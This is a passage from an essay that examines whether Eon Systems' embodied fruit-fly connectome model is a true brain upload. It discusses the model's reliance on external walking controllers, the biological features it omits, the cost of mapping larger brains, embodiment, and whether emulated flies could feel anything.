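One type of descending neuron sets the walking speed, and two others steer. A separate controller, not the brain model, places the six feet. The controller's makers had already trained it to imitate the way real flies walk. In grooming, similarly, the connectome carries the signal from the dusty antennae to the descending neurons for grooming, and a controller then moves the front legs. Eon's model has no ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn such commands into leg movements in a living fly.

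Eon Systems compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, from which you can tell a lot about where the car will go even if you ignore the engine. The company acknowledges that its model uses only a handful of a fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons. Its engineers set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. The model also includes a visual system, but the company calls its activity "decorative" because it has little influence on what the simulated fly does.

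In the demonstration, the connectome therefore selected among a few actions that the body could already perform. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that three rules could do the same job and produce much the same video: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward.

The biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team made a similar point with what they call a digital sphinx. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, they connected a model of the roundworm's nervous system, which has only 302 neurons, to a simulated fly body. They then trained an artificial network to convert the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated body walked like a fly, even though worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga, who models fly brains at the Janelia research campus in Virginia, told The Transmitter that any random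 network might produce a walking fly if it were connected to the body as Eon did.

In the sphinx, a trained network connected the worm's neurons to the legs, while Eon says it set the links in its fly by hand and used ready-made controllers. In both cases, most of the walking skill came from outside the connectome, so good walking is no evidence that the brain model is accurate.

Engineers could measure the connectome's contribution by shuffling its connections and running the demonstration again. Judging by the earlier result with MN9, a fly with a shuffled brain would rarely eat when it reached the banana, which would show that the wiring contributes to feeding. But if the shuffled brain still sent a signal to walk, the legs would move as gracefully as before. Eon doesn't mention such a test in its account.

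### Is it an upload?

Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study, is now head of engineering at Eon. He told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy", and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg has defended the word "upload" by saying that there are different levels of uploading. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that this standard would make any model that uses anatomical data about connections a partial upload, including the 2024 brain model before Eon gave it a body. The essay reserves the word for a copy that could do everything the original fly could and would respond to new situations as it would have.

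Some of the sharpest criticism came from supporters of uploading. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, warns in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a body with built-in skills can hide a brain model's failures. If the brain model sends a badly timed signal, the walking controller turns it into a normal step. The foundation would judge an emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly isn't performing a task. Block's table of replies is a good reason to agree, since it shows how little behaviour alone can reveal about its cause.

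If an emulation has to reproduce the internal causes of behaviour, Eon's fly is only partly an emulation. When it tastes sugar, signals pass through model neurons that correspond to the real ones, so its processing of the taste is at least a rough emulation. Its walking is only a simulation, because its legs move correctly but not from the same causes as a real fly's.

### What the model leaves out

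In the 2024 model, every neuron is silent unless something stimulates it. A human brain stays active without much outside input, which is why a person lying in a dark, quiet room can still daydream. If experience depends on this kind of background activity, the model would have no experience between stimuli. The silence also causes errors, because inhibiting a neuron that is already silent has no effect. The model failed to predict that activating one inhibitory cell type would make flies extend the proboscis. Shiu and colleagues suspect that in a living fly these cells inhibit neurons that otherwise prevent the extension.

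The model also leaves out neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits respond. It treats neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as ordinary excitatory neurons and can't represent hunger or tiredness, so it reacts to sugar the same way however much it has eaten. In people, drugs that act on dopamine and serotonin can change mood and perception. If an emulation of a person left out these chemicals but still worked and felt anything, it might recognise its daughter's face without feeling the usual warmth.

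The model cannot learn, because the strengths of its connections never change. A human emulation with this defect would have the person's old memories but form no lasting new ones. It might still have experiences from moment to moment, and most people would say that a patient with equally severe amnesia was still the same person. But someone who uploads to live much longer presumably wants to remember more than the last few seconds.

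Each model neuron is a single point, whereas a real neuron has branches that combine signals before they reach the cell body. The model also lacks gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between neurons, because they are not visible in the microscope images. A functionalist would worry about these omissions to the extent that they change how the network responds. Block would also worry that the model replaces the mechanism of signalling with arithmetic, because he suspects that experience depends on that mechanism.

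The model also omits the electrical activity in the fly's brain just before she died, which matters more to identity. A preserved brain has none of this activity left to record, so every neuron in the model starts at rest. The fly's last few moments are lost, and an uploaded person's last thoughts might be too.

Her memories may be lost as well. The model calculates the strength of every connection between two neurons by multiplying its number of synapses by 0.275. If she had learned to avoid a smell because some of her synapses grew stronger while their number stayed the same, the model would not include that change.

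The researchers also took the neurons' electrical properties from earlier work and tested the model's predictions on other flies. The tests support the claim that the model behaves like a fruit fly, but nobody has tested whether it behaves like the particular fly it was built from. The Carboncopies Foundation suggests asking whether an upload carries a particular individual's memories or synaptic strengths. It would call an upload without them a generic model.

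### Mice and people

Mapping a worm's neurons originally cost about $16,500 each. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, estimate that recent work on larval zebrafish has brought this down to roughly $100. At that price, mapping a mouse brain of 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and a human brain of 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. The true cost with present methods would probably be higher, because mammals' neurons are larger and more complicated in shape, so people need longer to check the tracing. The images of even a small mammal's brain could fill an exabyte (a million terabytes), and those of a human brain would take up at least 2,000 times as much.

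Researchers are developing cheaper methods. In expansion microscopy, they make the tissue swell until an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses. They can also label each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which helps software match up the fragments of each neuron. Unlike electron microscopy, this method can show many of the molecules that determine how a neuron behaves.

The shortage of recordings will be harder to overcome. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Using a slower method that tracks calcium, researchers have followed about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, which is under 2% of the neurons in a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording to lag behind mapping for the foreseeable future, and nobody can reliably work out what a neuron does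 from its structure. Scientists can study thousands of living flies to fill gaps in the map of a dead one. Studying other people would help less with uploading a person, because it can show how human neurons usually behave but not what that person remembers.

Computing power is less of a problem. A single graphics processor can run a model of an entire insect nervous system, and large clusters have run simplified simulations that approach the size of a human brain. The main limits at that scale are memory and the speed at which chips exchange data. The human-scale simulations cannot copy a particular person's brain, because no one has a complete human connectome.

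Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, fish and flies, and collecting data on the wiring, activity and molecules of the same individual to find out which details an emulation needs. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The news article *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* reported in March 2026 that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. That plan looks very optimistic, given how few people work on the problem and that it is still unclear which details matter.

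By September 2026, researchers had mapped the whole central nervous system of an adult male fruit fly, with more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Enthusiasts soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration said that it had overlearned one music track and did not work on others.

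### Does an emulation need a body?

The robot reply to Searle was about whether a body could give a program understanding. Engineers have a more practical reason to give an emulated brain a body, because the brain is hard to test without one. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether an emulation must include the whole body or could cover only the brain, or even just part of the brain.

A simulated body can test a brain emulation only if the body's controllers don't correct the brain's mistakes. The ideal body for the fly would have realistic joints and muscles but no built-in program for walking. The model neurons would then have to control each leg directly, and errors in the emulation would make the fly stumble.

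This became more realistic in June 2026, when researchers published a single map of a fly's brain and nerve cord in *Nature*. Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist who worked on the map, says in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* that earlier connectomes were like "a brain in a vat". The new map suggests that much of the control of a fly's body happens in local loops, in which sensory neurons in one body part influence that part's motor neurons. Even a perfect emulation of the brain would leave out many of these loops. Engineers would also need to know how much force each motor neuron's signal produces, which nobody has measured for most of them.

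A person may need less of the body to survive as themselves than a fly needs to walk. Someone whose spinal cord is cut at the neck cannot move their arms or legs, but they are still conscious and themselves. An upload could probably do without legs too, but it is harder to say whether it could do without signals from the heart and gut. The injured person still gets some of these signals through nerves that bypass the spinal cord, as well as hormones through the blood. Seth also thinks regulating the body is the basis of our emotions and moods.

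### Does the fly feel anything?

*So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (Mindplex, 2026) quotes a post in which Andregg called Eon's fly "a real uploaded animal". He said nobody knew what the fly's experience was, but that the company took seriously the possibility that it had any. Mineault states flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. He is more likely to be right about the present models, given how much they leave out. But he can't cite a measurement that proves it, and a better model would make his confidence harder to justify.

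A human upload starts from someone who was certainly conscious, so we can ask whether the copying preserved their experience. We cannot yet ask this about the fly, because there is no agreement on whether living flies experience anything. If they do not, a flawless emulation that felt nothing would be an accurate copy and not a functional zombie. If they do, a flawless emulation might feel what they feel or might be a functional zombie. It would walk, groom and eat the same way in all these cases, and unlike an emulated person, it could not claim to be conscious.

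Researchers could still use fly models to test an assumption behind Chalmers's argument, that something other than a neuron can do a neuron's job. If they added neuromodulators, learning, gap junctions and the nerve cord, and the model's neurons then fired as a living fly's do in every situation anyone tried, that would be strong evidence that a computer can reproduce the organisation of a whole animal brain. Supporters of the biological view could accept this and still deny that the model had experiences. If the model kept failing however much detail researchers added, that would be some evidence that neurons do something programs can't, and people hoping to upload themselves would have reason to worry.

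The models might also affect how we interpret the behaviour of living flies. Shiu and colleagues can explain why a fly cleans its dusty antennae by tracing the signal through a few cells, from the touch neurons to the grooming command, without mentioning an itch. This makes grooming weaker evidence that flies feel something. It is not evidence that they feel nothing, because we could also list every neuron that makes a person scratch without mentioning the itch, which the person does feel.
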